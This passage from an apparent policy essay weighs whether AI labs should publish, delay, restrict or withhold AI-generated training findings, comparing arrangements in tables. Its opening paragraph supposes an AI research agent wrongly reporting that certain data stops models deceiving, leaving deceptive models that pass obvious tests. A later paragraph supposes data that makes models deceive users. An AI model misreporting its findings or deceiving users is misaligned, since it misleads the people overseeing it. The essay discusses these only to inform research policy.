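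A false explanation of what makes training efficient does limited damage, because a rival lab that tries it uses some chip time, sees no gain and moves on. False explanations about safety are worse because they can be hard to tell from true ones. If an agent wrongly reports that a certain kind of data stops models from deceiving people, a model trained on that data may still pass the obvious tests, and the lab may stop looking for deception. Anthropic said in April 2026, when discussing its automated researchers, that problems in alignment research are often fuzzier than those in capabilities research, and that evaluating experiments could become a bigger bottleneck than thinking of them.

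Putting a finding into words doesn't make it legible. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The manuscript consists entirely of sentences and formulas, but it isn't legible to him by the definition used for the argument. A publication rule for "explanations" would need somebody to decide which documents count, and nobody would have time to do that for hundreds of documents.

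### When AI systems read them

AI systems also read published findings. In the GPU kernel tests described earlier, leading models turned an expert's explanation into faster code without seeing the expert's program or settings. A lab with few engineers can now give a paper to an agent and ask for a working implementation.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this widens the Goldilocks zone at the bottom, because groups that could not have applied a finding now can. It may also narrow the zone at the top, because a lab whose agents run hundreds of experiments a day will discover more for itself and learn less from other people's papers. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. If both are real, publication would matter less than it used to for leading labs and more for small labs and individuals that can afford the test runs.

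### Ways to publish, and to hold back

A lab has several choices between putting everything online and telling nobody.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check, correct and build on the finding | Any lab with enough chips can use it | Nothing to enforce, and no way back |
| Delay | Gives the lab time to test the finding and reduces the gain to rivals | Safety researchers elsewhere wait as long as rivals do | Good, until staff leave or a rival publishes |
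| Finding without the recipe | Outsiders learn what is possible and what to look for | Readers can't check it properly | Weak, since skilled readers and AI agents can fill in much of the rest |
| Vetted group | Safety researchers in several organisations can use it | Few people check it, and newcomers are left out | Depends on promises and non-disclosure agreements |
| Outside evaluators | Someone independent can check the lab's claims and its next model | Other safety researchers learn little | Voluntary so far, though a law could require access |
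| Secrecy | Nothing spreads through papers | No outside checks, and the leader's advantage may grow | Partial, because people change jobs |

Publishing AI-generated findings about training in full is a practical option. Anthropic released the code and data from its April study and the search system from its August study. Both studies concerned alignment, where the company had the most to gain from other people's work.

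The effect of delaying publication depends on how close other labs are to making the same finding. In the previous section's example, other labs start using a finding three months after publication and would have had it on their own after nine. A three-month delay would halve the effect of publication on them, to four or five days averaged over the year, and a six-month delay would remove it. If no other lab was close, a six-month delay would only postpone their gain. Either way, safety researchers get the finding later by the length of the delay, unless the lab sends it to them early.

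A lab might publish a finding without the recipe by announcing that it tunes small models and transfers the settings to large ones, but leaving out the formula. A strong rival would then know the method works and start deriving the formula. A university group would probably get less from the announcement. This may keep findings from the people least likely to build a dangerous model while showing the most capable labs where to look. Publishing the recipe without the reasons, the opposite choice, is roughly what the argument supports for search results.

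Soares's network would be a vetted group. One commenter on his post suggested lists of trusted people and organisations, non-disclosure agreements and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that research would become less efficient. Membership would be awkward because many of the people best able to use findings about training work for the companies that train the largest models, and the network is supposed to keep the findings from their colleagues. The law would do little to stop a member who changed jobs from using a principle they remembered.

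Guidelines without penalties do little to constrain companies. The independent panel that advises OpenAI on mathematics published its recommendations a week before the October release. The panel asked companies to publish promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. The panel had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, complained in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had completely ignored the recommendations and that the panel then left the mathematical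 community to judge whether OpenAI had followed them.

OpenAI disclosed less than the panel had asked for. A norm of withholding explanations would have the opposite problem, because closed labs would be glad to follow it. A company could hide an efficiency gain to protect its lead and say it was acting for safety, and outsiders could not tell whether that was true. This is a good reason to combine any withholding with disclosure to evaluators, who could at least ask whether the company had used the finding in its own models.

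Some of the panel's advice would also work differently for training. Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because that is how open science works. For training research, a list of failures would make the successes easier to judge, since readers could see how many attempts were made and how likely some were to succeed by luck. But it would also spare rivals from repeating the failed experiments, so a lab that published everything for the sake of honesty would give away more than one that published only what worked.

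### The four findings again

The four specimen findings show how far these choices depend on readability. The last column assumes that evaluators see all four.

| Finding | Portable | Value for safety | Under the argument | With portability and safety value weighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate rule | Yes | Modest | Hold back | Delay if the leading labs lack it, otherwise publish |
| Account of a faulty data loader | No | Modest | Hold back | Publish |
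| Optimiser found by search | Yes | None known | Release | Hold back or delay |
| Forty tuned settings | No | None known | Release | Publish if anyone wants them |

The learning-rate rule best supports the argument, because any lab can use it. But publishing it would also let safety researchers with little money train better models for their experiments. If the leading labs don't already have such a rule, a delay is reasonable because the rule works widely. Its readability adds little to the case for delay, since labs could use the µP rule without having the right explanation.

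Withholding the account of the faulty data loader would protect nothing, and the account might help a safety researcher elsewhere avoid mistaking a similar spike for something the model had learned.

The optimiser would spread easily, and since nobody knows why it works, nobody knows what else it changes in a model. One argument for releasing it is that outsiders might work out the explanation, but a lab could get some of that benefit by showing the optimiser to a vetted group first.

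Whether a lab publishes the forty settings matters little for safety. It might keep them private for commercial reasons, because they reveal the size of its model and its cluster.

A finding's value for safety can also outweigh concerns about its portability. Suppose agents discover why a certain kind of data makes models deceive their users, and the explanation holds for every model anyone tries. A lab should publish it, even though it is as readable and portable as the learning-rate rule, because every developer can use it to fix the problem. If the agents instead find a program that reliably reduces deception for reasons nobody understands, the lab should probably publish that too, with a warning, so the difference in readability between the two findings doesn't change the decision.

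Readability indirectly strengthens the case for publishing a safety finding. Other researchers can test a stated reason, so a readable finding is easier to trust and more useful when conditions change, which increases its value for safety. In Premise 5, however, readability is a reason for caution.

To sort findings by portability, a lab has to arrange test runs on another training stack. A lab with hundreds of AI-generated findings can't do this for all of them, but it could test the ones that would matter most if they spread, rather than use readability as a shortcut, as it will be tempted to do. Suppose 20 out of 722 findings have a claimed gain of more than 1.5x. At 16 machine-days each, testing those 20 on somebody else's open code would take ten machines about a month. Findings with small gains could be published untested, as long as someone tracks their combined gain, because seventy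 independent gains of 1.01x compound to about 2x.
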